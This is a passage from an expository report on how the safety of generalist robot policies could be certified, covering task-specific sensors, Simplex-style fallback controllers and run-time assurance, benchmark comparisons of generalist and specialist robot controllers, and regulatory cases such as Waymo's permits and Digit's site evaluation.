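On a fixed task, an engineer can often find a cheap, suitable sensor. The models in *FailBench* struggled to tell from video whether a part was properly in place, but on a production line a simple switch like the one under the printed tray can detect this. Four of the sources in *FailBench* had recorded force or sound, but the models received only images. Their poor scores on assembly are therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier could do with contact signals.

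A torque reading works in a similar way. Suppose a screw should reach 2 newton-metres between its third and fourth turns. If it reaches that torque after one turn, it has probably gone in crooked, and if it never does, the thread may be damaged. One line of ordinary software can apply this rule. An engineer can list the ways the sensor might fail and test each one without needing a model of how screws behave.

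Such checks can also avoid most false alarms. Suppose a robot seats a part badly once in 1,000 attempts, and the switch catches every badly seated part but wrongly rejects one good part in 100,000. In 100,000 attempts there would be about 100 real alarms and one false one, so about 99% of the alarms would be real.

The torque rule works only if the screw is known in advance. A jar lid, a tap and a medicine bottle each need a different torque, so a generalist has to recognise the object before software can choose the limit. The verifier would then need general understanding again. A torque sensor also cannot detect a person beside the arm, so the cell still needs its fence.

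These advantages come from the task, not the type of controller. A generalist policy that tightens the same screw all day can use the same sensor as a specialist. If the manufacturer limits the kitchen robot to a fixed list of tasks, it can add checks for some of them, such as a knife rack that senses whether every knife is back in its slot. Each check covers only its own task, so an instruction such as "clean up" would still need a verifier that can interpret the whole scene.

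## Can a simpler fallback controller carry the safety claim?

A verifier's alarm protects people only if the robot then does something safe. One design hands control to a second, simpler controller that engineers can analyse in full. If that controller can always bring the robot to a safe state in time, the manufacturer can base the safety claim on it and leave the generalist policy uncertified.

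### A trusted controller behind an unproven one

The design, called Simplex, was first meant for factories and defence systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wrote *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* to help plants that kept outdated software because replacing it was too risky. In one of their examples, the last attempt to change the control code had halted production, so the plant turned down an improvement that had worked in a pilot. Running copies of a program on several computers and following the majority does not solve this, because an upgrade has no effect until most of the copies have it, and then a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

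A Simplex system instead has an unproven main controller, a trusted backup and a switch between them. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum (a rod that falls over without constant correction) while spectators rewrote the main controller and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. The program has a slow sorting routine that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. A small checker prevents the fast routine from altering the items as it rearranges them, then checks the order of the result. If the list is out of order or late, the slow routine sorts it instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place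 of the fast routine.

Robot commands are harder to check than lists, because nobody can say whether an arm movement is the correct way to "clean up". Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup controller could still take over safely after the command, and allows the command if it could. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

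### The recoverable set

As before, let x be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and F the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the backup, if it took over immediately, would keep x out of F from then on. The reachability analysis described earlier finds the states from which at least one possible behaviour would do so. R is usually smaller than that set because it depends on what one particular backup can do.

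The switch lets a command through only if R contains every state the robot could reach before the backup can take effect. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Consider a mobile robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a person who is standing still. Its backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The robot needs

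1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.30 + 1.125 ≈ 1.4 metres.

The switch has to act while at least that much distance remains. If it acted only when the person was 1.2 metres away, the robot would hit them at about 0.7 metres per second.

The policy remains in control during the 0.2 seconds and may accelerate instead of holding its speed. If it accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, the robot would need almost 1.8 metres to stop, so the designer has to use that larger figure or cap the speed in the motor drives. R also shrinks on a wet floor, where halving the braking force would increase the stopping distance to about 2.6 metres. Near a blind corner, where a person might not be visible until they are 1 metre away, the robot must already have slowed to 1.2 metres per second.

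### What the certificate would cover

Aviation calls this approach run-time assurance and has a standard for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, applies to any "complex function" developed outside aviation's usual methods, including machine learning. The complex function can remain unassured, but everything around it needs evidence in proportion to the danger. The table applies the standard's components to the mobile robot.

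| Component | Job on the mobile robot | Evidence an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Reject missing or impossible distance readings | Tests with faulty sensors |
| Safety monitor | Compare the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance | Sensor range and worst-case timing |
| Switch | Connect either the policy or the backup to the motors | Proof that exactly one is always in control |
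| Recovery function (the backup) | Brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder | Stopping distances for each load and floor |
| Complex function (the policy) | Decide where to go and what to do | None, for the worst-case claim about collisions |

Such a certificate does not cover task success, so a robot that brakes every few metres and never reaches the sink could still meet every requirement in the table.

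The safety claim also excludes hazards the monitor cannot detect. ASTM defines the system's coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some backup can keep the system safe. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within that overlap. The mobile robot's certificate could therefore cover collisions with people its laser can detect, but not hazards from the contents of a glass.

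Evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup stays valid when the policy's weights change, as with the safety filters described earlier. One aim of the 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the complex function after the first certification with few changes to the approval.

The policy must also be unable to disable its supervisor. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. A large network on the same computer could delay the backup by using up memory bandwidth. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes partitioning the processor's cache and reserving memory bandwidth to limit this interference. It tests the design on a pendulum and a small wheeled rover.

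Even with a good backup, a policy that needs rescuing too often can make the robot too dangerous. If the policy needs rescuing once an hour and one rescue in 10,000 fails, the robot has a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the PL d limit. With the same backup, a policy that needs rescuing once every 100 hours would just meet the limit. About 300 hours of testing without a rescue would be enough to show that the policy meets this rate, whereas supporting the whole claim by testing alone would take 3 million hours. The calculation assumes that rescues are no more likely to fail in the situations where the policy fails. ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

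### When stopping is dangerous

Sha and colleagues made the trusted safety unit optional because some machines are fail-safe, meaning they cause no damage when something goes wrong. The stacking arm is nearly fail-safe because its brakes hold it in place when its drives stop, so it needs no fallback beyond the gate switch and the safety controller.

A walking robot, like the humanoid in the Siemens trials, needs a balancing policy to stop without falling, so its backup is itself a learned controller.

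If a surgical robot freezes with a cutting tool inside a patient, the rigidly held blade can tear tissue that moves as the patient breathes. Pulling the tool out may do more damage if the robot has lost track of its position. A better fallback might stop the cutter and let the arm yield to gentle pressure until the surgeon takes over, but the right response depends on the tool and the tissue.

A robot holding a hot pan cannot safely let go or freeze, so its fallback controller has to put the pan down somewhere clear and heatproof before a child arrives. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing such controllers do not set a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. A controller that only reaches a safe state eventually may put the pan down too late.

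If the backup has to search an unfamiliar kitchen for a free surface, it needs much of the perception that made the policy hard to certify. The manufacturer can avoid this by restricting the policy, as the 777's normal controller is kept within the limits of the secondary one. Before the robot lifts a pan, ordinary software could record which stove ring it is on and a path back to that ring. The policy could then carry the pan only while sensors confirmed that the ring was off and the path was clear. The backup stays simple, but the robot could no longer carry the pan to a table in the next room.

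### Three ways to end a somersault

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of backup matters. Ju, Liu and colleagues trained three policies for humanoid robots that perform flips. The nominal policy completes the flip, the abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet, and the protective-fall policy lets the robot fall while trying to shield its head and hands.

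Two learned predictors, one for the nominal policy and one for the abort policy, estimate 50 times a second how likely each policy is to avoid a fall over roughly the next second. The robot continues the flip while the nominal policy's score is high enough, aborts if only the abort policy's score is high enough, and otherwise falls protectively. Each predictor in effect estimates its policy's recoverable set, but the estimate is not proven correct.

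The team first tested each policy separately on a simulated Unitree G1, and varied the physics and disturbances more and more widely.

| Policy | What counts as success | Training-level variation | Twice as wide | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Completes the flip | 100% | 86% | 15% |
| Abort | Ends upright | 100% | 89% | 62% |
| Protective fall | Keeps the head off the ground | 100% | 98% | 96% |

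The less a policy has to achieve, the longer it remains reliable. This supports the central idea of Simplex, although each policy is judged by a different standard of success, and the standards get easier further down the table.

In a further simulation with random disturbances, the complete system cut the share of flips in which the robot's head hit the ground from 27.7% to 1.6%, while the share of completed flips fell only from 62.1% to 59.6%. Ju and colleagues also tried training a single network to do everything, but even with the best of these, the robot's head hit the ground in 10.1% of flips. The single networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip, which is some evidence for keeping the backup and the switch separate from the policy.

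The safest combination depends on who or what needs protecting. With only the abort policy as backup, the robot fell in 7.4% of flips but hit its head in 5.0%. The complete system fell in 26.1%, because it often used a protective fall. Ju and colleagues wanted to prevent damage to the robot, so they favoured the complete system. A child standing beside the robot might be safer with the abort-only version, because it falls less often.

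On a real LimX Oli humanoid, the abort policy returned the robot to a standing position in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall shielded the head and hands in 12 of 16. With automatic switching, the selected policy achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 38%. That may be good enough to reduce damage to robots in a laboratory, but a safety function near people would need to be far more reliable.

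### Specialists that take over to finish the job

Other systems switch to a narrower controller for steps that need precision. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a VLA controls the arm by default, and a small network switches between the VLA and trained specialists based on the recent history of the VLA's internal state. When a real arm had to pick up a connector and plug it in, the combined system succeeded in 23 of 35 trials, compared with 3 of 35 for the VLA alone.

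These specialists improve task success, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure injuries, contact forces or damage, so the results do not show whether the robot became safer. Unlike the fallback controller in Simplex, the specialists are learned networks that have not been proven safe, and they take over when a step needs precision, whether or not anything is going wrong.

The experiments also show that switching can cause new failures. In simulated tests with altered scenes, specialists for picking up and placing a bowl turned 172 failures into successes but also 92 successes into failures. Gains were small or absent with four other VLAs, most of which already did well. If a safety switch caused new failures at that rate, an assessor would have to count them against it.

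Delaying the handover also reduced success, from 91.5% to 86.2% in one simulated test, when the system finished its current sequence of planned actions first. A safety switch should cancel queued actions at once. If the mobile robot carried out another half-second of planned motion before braking, it would need an extra 0.75 metres to stop.

### Does every task need its own backup?

If every task needs its own fallback, the safety case must still cover every task. A kitchen robot with 1,000 tasks would need 1,000 fallbacks, each with its own recoverable set and evidence, and would have none for a task nobody had foreseen. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, raise a related problem with robots that learn from demonstrations. Safety assurance for collaborative robots is task-specific, so they argue that each newly learned task must be assured.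 They suggest that software could generate a safety monitor for each task while the robot is in use.

A backup controller responds to the robot's physical situation, whatever the instruction was. If the gripper is empty, the robot can brake and hold still. If it is carrying a cold, solid object, it can do the same and keep its grip. If it is pouring, it should first turn the container upright, and if it is carrying something hot, it should return the object along the recorded path. These four backups would cover a very large number of household tasks. The robot could choose between them using simple sensors. A force sensor in the wrist detects a load, the joint angles show whether a container is tilted, and an infrared thermometer detects heat.

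ASTM allows several recovery functions, with a priority scheme to choose among them. The monitor must also be able to switch from one to another. With four recovery functions there are twelve possible switches, which engineers can examine one by one.

This reply works well for collisions, drops and spills. The number of backups depends on the kinds of load and contact, so a new instruction needs a new backup only if it introduces a new physical situation. Helping someone out of a chair would introduce one, because neither holding still nor letting go is safe while the robot supports a person's weight. The manufacturer would have to develop another backup or exclude the task.

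A simpler fallback controller cannot carry the safety claim alone when no backup action can undo the harm. Once bleach has mixed with ammonia, turning the glass upright does not remove the gas, and a robot cannot remove a peanut that a guest has eaten. For such hazards, the last recoverable state comes before the action, so the safety claim depends on a monitor that can identify the action's consequences in advance. That monitor has the accuracy limits described earlier.

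So far there is little experimental evidence that a few backup controllers can protect a robot across many tasks. Zhu and colleagues used one pickup specialist for several objects in simulation, but they used it to improve task success rather than safety. Ju and colleagues used the same two backups with 16 partly trained versions of a flip policy, and the backups protected the robot's head throughout, so a backup can keep working when the policy it protects changes. However, all 16 versions attempted the same movement.

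Ju and colleagues trained the abort policy on states in which the nominal policy might hand over control. They found that matching the predictors' training states to those in actual use mattered more than the choice of network, memory length and sensors combined. This suggests a difficulty for generalists, which can hand over in far more varied states than a robot that performs one flip. A learned backup would have to train on that variety, whereas a braking backup with a proof needs only the distance, speed and load.

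### A person as the fallback

A remote operator could handle situations that no simple controller covers. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but requires the designer to account for every delay, from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Even an attentive operator is slower than the automatic backup. If the operator takes one second to react, and the video and commands together add half a second, the mobile robot travels 2.25 metres before it starts to brake and about 3.4 metres in all, compared with 1.4 metres for the backup. An operator who has to answer a call and work out what is happening may need half a minute. The robot therefore has to reach a state it can hold without help before it calls anyone.

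Workload adds to the delay. If each of 1,000 robots calls once every ten hours and a call takes five minutes on average, about 8.3 operators are busy at any time. Because calls arrive at random, queues form even when there are enough operators for the average load. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly six minutes with nine operators and about 14 seconds with twelve.

The formula assumes that robots call independently, but robots with the same policy may all meet the same difficulty at once, for example after a faulty update. Twelve operators can handle 144 calls an hour, so if all 1,000 robots called at once, the last would wait almost seven hours. A robot that can safely hold a cup for 14 seconds may not be able to do so for seven hours, so it should put down whatever it is carrying before it joins the queue.

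An operator who takes over can also make mistakes, particularly with a delayed or narrow view of the room. Sha counts human operators among the components that engineers cannot verify. One of his examples is a patient-controlled morphine pump, which has to be safe even when the patient makes an unsafe request. By the same reasoning, the monitor and the automatic backup should stay active while a person is steering the robot.

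## Do specialist controllers fail less often than generalists?

The safeguards described so far work best with narrow controllers, but a narrow controller can still fail more often than a generalist. Suppose the stacking arm's program stops and calls a worker whenever a carton is out of place, which happens once in 200 cartons. A generalist policy in the same cell might fail only once in 10,000. The generalist would be far more reliable at stacking, but the program would be easier to assure. An assessor can read the program and confirm that it stops, whereas only a very long test would reveal what the generalist does when it fails. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, adds that factories need consistent behaviour, while a VLA's output may vary from run to run and shift with small changes in the image or the wording of the instruction.

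### A general-purpose model against robot-trained ones

The best evidence that breadth improves performance comes from Apple. Bagherieh and colleagues compared AMP1, in which a general-purpose AI model writes code to move an arm, with models trained for robot control. In simulation, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 pick-and-place tasks, without training or practice on them. The best VLA on the public leaderboard had reached 49.2% and the best world-action model (WAM) 42.9%. NVIDIA, which hosts the leaderboard, now lists AMP1 at 86.0% over 3,000 attempts and the best WAM at 46.2%.

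In this test, AMP1 had the advantage of receiving depth measurements and exact camera positions, while VLAs and WAMs typically work from colour images alone. These extra inputs explain little of the gap, because a version of AMP1 with only colour images still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts. AMP1 also benefited because the simulator paused while the model was computing, so nothing could slip, roll or arrive in the meantime.

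The real-arm trial described earlier compared AMP1 with π0.5 (a successor to the VLA π0) and FLUX 3 Action (a WAM). Each policy attempted the same twelve tasks nine times. The table shows four of the tasks and the totals. Times are averages over successful attempts only.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1 without error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 of 9, 26 s | 9 of 9, 30 s | 9 of 9, 182 s | 9 of 9, 201 s |
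| Pack canned foods into the bin | 2 of 9, 78 s | 7 of 9, 40 s | 9 of 9, 208 s | 3 of 9, 157 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 of 9, 143 s | 2 of 9, 79 s | 9 of 9, 403 s | 8 of 9, 293 s |
| Put all the lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9, 190 s | 8 of 9, 181 s |
| All twelve tasks | 30 of 108, 62 s | 49 of 108, 44 s | 104 of 108, 280 s | 94 of 108, 283 s |

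The robot-trained models often picked up the wrong object, sometimes the hammer. AMP1 rarely misunderstood a task but was slow. On the cube and banana, where every policy succeeded every time, it took six to seven times as long as the others.

π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action are specialists only in the sense that Bagherieh and colleagues use, not single-task machines, and neither had specially practised the twelve tasks. The trial therefore shows that general knowledge helps with unfamiliar requests.

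### What the collision stop contributed

Most of AMP1's difficulties on the real arm came from collisions with the table, the walls of the bin or the arm itself. The arm's own controller has a collision reflex that interrupts motion when the estimated outside force or torque passes a threshold. AMP1 could then clear the error through the controller, plan a different motion and carry on. For π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, such an interruption ended the trial.

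The last column of the table gives the fairer comparison because interruptions ended AMP1's trials too. In that column, AMP1 failed 14 times and FLUX 3 Action failed 59 times. AMP1 therefore had about a quarter as many failures, compared with about a fifteenth in the headline result. AMP1 did worse than FLUX 3 Action at packing cans, where the gripper works close to the bin.

A reflex that stops the arm regardless of the policy's commands is good safety design, but letting the policy clear the stop is more questionable. With cans, the worst result is probably a dent, but if the arm had stopped against someone's hand, its next motion could crush the hand. In the stacking cell, only a worker outside the fence can restart the arm. The success rate also counts a trial with five collisions the same as a trial with none. Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that neither AMP1 nor its robot-trained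 rivals are ready for mission-critical settings.

### How well do generalists do factory work?

Factory work is harder for generalists because parts arrive on a schedule and have to fit. The stacking line delivers a carton every six seconds, but AMP1's quickest task on the real arm took 94 seconds on average, long enough for 15 more cartons to arrive.

*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested five generalist policies on simulated transfers to and from conveyors, with time limits and close-fitting slots. Each policy failed all 360 of its attempts. The team then gave π0.5 a simple task, at which it succeeded 97.0% of the time, and made the task harder in stages. Success fell to 43.8% after four stages, and to 2.1% once the robot had to handle several objects in a row. Each stage kept the earlier changes, so the results don't isolate one cause, but long sequences seem to be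 a bigger problem than any single tolerance.

The five policies had learned from a benchmark of household tasks, and their scores of zero mean that little of that skill carried over to the conveyor. The test did not measure what a policy could achieve with the right training. Sung and colleagues also trained π0.5 partly on conveyor tasks and tested it separately on a real arm. It placed 25 of 72 parts in a tray when the belt moved at 3 centimetres per second and 17 of 72 at 5 centimetres per second.

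*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with much more preparation, at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The team adapted π0.5 to one job, which was to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. They added fixtures and lighting and recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of work. Success rates still fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. Many failures began with a poor camera view. The team had also dropped the step of shaking each bag to settle its contents, because π0.5 has no memory and struggles with repeated motions.

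The robotics company Generalist AI reports that its model GEN-1, announced in April 2026, averaged 99% success on a set of tasks where its previous model had managed 64%. The company also says GEN-1 folded boxes more than 200 times in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times without anyone stepping in. *Habilis-β* (2026) points out that success rates usually describe a single attempt from a carefully prepared start, so GEN-1's long unbroken runs are better evidence than most. However, the company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on others. Even at 99%, a robot that folds a box every 12 seconds would spoil one about every 20 minutes.

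GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task, so these figures describe a general model adapted to one job at a time, as at Siemens. They are stronger evidence for broad training than for a single policy that does everything on request.

Kube and colleagues checked 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, real-time operation and ease of integration. They used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements and validated its work against experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they typically did well in a few areas and poorly in the rest. The study measured readiness for factory use rather than failure rates, so a model that scored badly could still be very good at picking things up.

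### The missing comparison with an engineered cell

No published trial appears to compare a generalist policy with a conventional engineered cell on the same job. The nearest evidence comes from simulations that include hand-written programs. Bagherieh and colleagues report that, in one set of seven tasks, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 attempts, while programs written and debugged by human experts succeeded in 82.6%. On two household tasks, AMP1 scored 96% and the human-written programs 54%. NVIDIA lists a score of 42.3% on RoboLab-120 for a system that combines conventional motion planning with a neural network, which is close to the scores of the best WAMs.

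None of those programs had the fixtures that make a conventional robot dependable, and in the seven-task set the objects started in random positions. Sung and colleagues summarise published results in which conventional controllers typically repeat a position to within a millimetre, while generalists have shown errors of about a centimetre in some precision tests. A robot with errors that large would usually miss the hole in the earlier peg example, which allowed 0.4 millimetres. So for a fixed job in a well-built cell, the conventional controller is probably still more reliable, though this is an inference from separate experiments and could soon be out of date.

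### Turning a generalist into a specialist

A manufacturer can also use a generalist to train a specialist. Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, describe a method in which a small network first imitates successful attempts by a generalist, then improves by practising on the real robot. A larger network, the evaluator, scores the practice. In simplified form, the small network's reward for each short stretch of movement is

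reward = outcome − time cost − β × risk + α × gain in progress.

The outcome is positive for a verified success, negative for a failure and zero until the attempt ends. The risk is the evaluator's estimate that the attempt will eventually fail, and α and β set how much the last two terms count. The reward includes both terms because progress alone can be misleading. Pushing a crooked connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to straighten it looks like a setback. After training, the developers remove the generalist and the evaluator, and only the small network runs on the robot.

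Tan and colleagues tried this on two real tasks, with 300 practice attempts for each.

| Policy | Peg in hole | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 as released | 40% | 50% |
| π0.5 adapted to the task | 78% | 82% |
| Small network, imitation only | 30% | 38% |
| Small network, practice without the risk term | 82% | 88% |
| Small network, full method | 91% | 93% |

The specialist averaged 92% and the adapted generalist 80%. The specialist was also quicker, responding within about 22 milliseconds, compared with about 94 for π0.5. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 2 centimetres in the shorter time and 9 in the longer.

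The specialist practised and learned from its own failures, while the adapted generalist only studied recordings of successes. That practice may account for the difference, so the result does not show that small networks are inherently more reliable. Each method was also trained only once per task, and Tan and colleagues say that the numbers of test attempts are not fully documented.

### Is the resulting specialist easier to assure?

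Specialist controllers are easier to certify in some respects. A network that can only put a peg in a hole has no other skills for a user to request, so the manufacturer does not have to show that it would refuse such requests. Retraining it also does not invalidate the safety evidence for other specialists.

Little else changes. The specialist still acts on camera images, which is the main obstacle to a proof. It may also have copied faults from the generalist it imitated. The risk term penalises failure at the task, so the robot could learn to protect the peg without learning to protect a person's hand. Tan and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee.

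Zhang and Anwar, of the University of Southern California, argue in a blog post that robots should keep specialising on their own at work. In their experiments, an hour of practice improved policies fivefold. A robot that keeps learning soon differs from the one an assessor tested, so for certification it would be better to finish the practice first and then freeze the weights.

A specialist can also be an ordinary program. Bagherieh and colleagues describe a rival system, ASPIRE, in which a general-purpose model writes a program for one task and debugs it over repeated runs. The robot then works without the model. On the two household tasks where human-written programs scored 54%, ASPIRE's programs succeeded every time. An inspector can read such a program before the robot moves, although any network it uses to recognise objects would remain hard to check. The generalist has the same role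 here as in the earlier printed tray example.

### Could a generalist handle surprises more safely?

Success on routine work may be the wrong basis for comparing specialists with generalists. Suppose a carton arrives with its base split open. A specialist stacking program grips it in the usual place, swings it towards the pallet and scatters bottles across the floor. A generalist might detect the split and set the carton aside. If most injuries happen in unexpected situations, the policy that recognises more of the scene could be safer, even if it makes more mistakes on ordinary cartons.

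Generalists show this kind of understanding. In one simulated task, a shelf that no camera could see blocked the arm. AMP1 inferred from the interrupted motion that something was there and changed its approach. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a demonstration of GEN-1's successor in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot used the banana instead.

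The same resourcefulness could injure someone. If a person's shoulder, rather than a shelf, had blocked the arm, the robot should not have tried to find another way past. Generalist AI acknowledges that such unplanned behaviour can be a liability. A narrow controller can also be protected from some surprises, since a scale or a light beam can detect many bad cartons and stop the arm, so its main weakness is the problems these checks miss.

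Which controller is safer depends on how common surprises are. Let s be the share of work cycles that contain one, r the chance of a dangerous failure in a routine cycle, and u the chance in a surprising one. The overall rate is

(1 − s) × r + s × u.

As an invented example, suppose the specialist has an r of 1 in a million and a u of 1 in 10, while the generalist has an r of 1 in 10,000 and a u of 1 in 100. Their failure rates are equal when s is about 1 in 900, or one surprise every hour and a half at ten cartons a minute. If surprises are rarer than that, as they should be in a well-kept cell, the specialist is safer. In a kitchen, where almost every job includes something unplanned, the generalist would be much safer. With measured values, the break-even s could be much higher or lower.

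### Are more capable policies also less dangerous?

Simulated benchmarks that score safety separately from success give some idea of r and u, but their results don't all agree. Two suggest that a more capable policy would also be safer. *SafeManip* (2026) finds that failed attempts break safety rules 1.7 to 7 times as often as successful ones, given the same number of opportunities, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that weaker models tend to fail more dangerously.

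Comparisons between individual policies are less encouraging. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 VLAs against limits on things like contact force, spilling and disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop attempts, yet each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of them. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits in fewer attempts (72.0% against 77.4%). The gap between success and safety is larger when the task deliberately includes a hazard. In *SafeStage* (2026), 71% of successful attempts were unsafe, and a general reminder to be careful made little difference.

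Many of these violations would not hurt anyone. Fan and colleagues count pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres as unsafe, and their scenes contain no people. A low violation rate can also be misleading. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety of policies without task-specific training came from attempts in which the robot never touched the objects it was supposed to handle.

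A better test would run a generalist and an engineered controller in the same cell, with the same guarding, and record every dangerous event whether or not the task succeeded. These would include contact above the force limit, a thrown load, and a restart while something was trapped. To estimate u, evaluators could stage surprises, such as a split carton or an instrumented dummy hand in the arm's path. With the invented rates above, 200 staged surprises would produce about 20 dangerous failures from the specialist and two from the generalist, enough to tell them apart. Estimating r would take far longer because routine dangerous failures are rare.

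## What have regulators and certifiers approved so far?

Regulators have already let robots work on or near people without such a test. The table lists four cases where someone other than the maker has examined a robot that acts with some autonomy.

| Robot | Task | Operational domain | Evidence | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi in California | Drive passengers to an address | Stated areas, roads and conditions | The company's own tests and certification, then crash reports | Two state agencies |
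| Digit, a humanoid | Move plastic bins | One customer's warehouse, behind barriers | Inspection of hazards on site | A private test laboratory |
| Driverless forklift with NVIDIA safety software | Load a trailer | One loading area with fixed cameras | Inspection of the safety concept only | TÜV Rheinland, a certification company |
| TSolution One, a surgical robot | Cut bone to a surgeon's plan | One clamped knee | Comparison with an existing device, with supporting tests | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

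### Robotaxis

In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software before a company puts it on the road. Car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for things like brakes and airbags, and the states decide who may operate them without a driver. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permit to deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission issues a separate permit to carry paying passengers.

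To get its first Californian permits, Waymo had to state its operational domain and certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside it. It also had to certify, from its own test results, that the cars were safe. The rules at the time set no road test or maximum crash rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit, as it did with Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

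By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

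The human figures come from police records for the areas where Waymo operates, exclude freeways, and are adjusted for the districts where Waymo drives most. The injury figure is also adjusted for the roughly one third of injury crashes that go unreported to police. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.03 per million miles, which is a seventh of the human rate.

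An outside study supports part of this record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, describes its study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 of these crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo does, so nobody can calculate a rate for its rivals. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the findings to the driverless vehicles it covers.

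Waymo's mileage now almost equals the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for their target. That doesn't show whether Waymo meets the target, because its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and its software has changed over those miles. For certification, the order of events matters more. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before it had driven most of these miles. It uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and checks the crash record afterwards. So the states let the service start based on the company's own argument and a limited domain, before these statistics were available.

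Waymo's cars are also compared with human drivers, whereas a safety function in a factory has to meet a limit on how often it fails. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours, so Waymo's cars were in an injury crash about once every 60,000 hours. That is 17 times as often as a safety function at PL d may fail. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because, according to *Rise of the machines*, its cars were unlikely to be the main contributor to a crash. But it shows how much easier a standard is to meet when the alternative is a human driver. Kitchen robots have no such human benchmark yet. Hospital records count kitchen injuries but not the hours people spend in kitchens, so creating a benchmark would mean combining those records with surveys of how people use their time.

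A robotaxi is also a specialist. The passenger gives it little more than a destination, and it does one task in a domain that the company expands city by city. IIHS puts Waymo's cars at Level 4 of the usual driving automation scale, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. No car has reached Level 5, which would require no supervision in any conditions.

### What did the inspectors of a humanoid inspect?

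Digit is a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that carries bins and baskets in warehouses and factories. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* announces that Digit passed a field evaluation at a customer's warehouse. A nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private body that OSHA accepts as competent, checked for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Agility calls Digit "regulatory-approved" as a result. This is an overstatement, because Agility also acknowledges that these evaluations are site-specific, so the approval covers only a robot as installed in one building. Nothing in Agility's description suggests that the laboratory assessed a learned policy.

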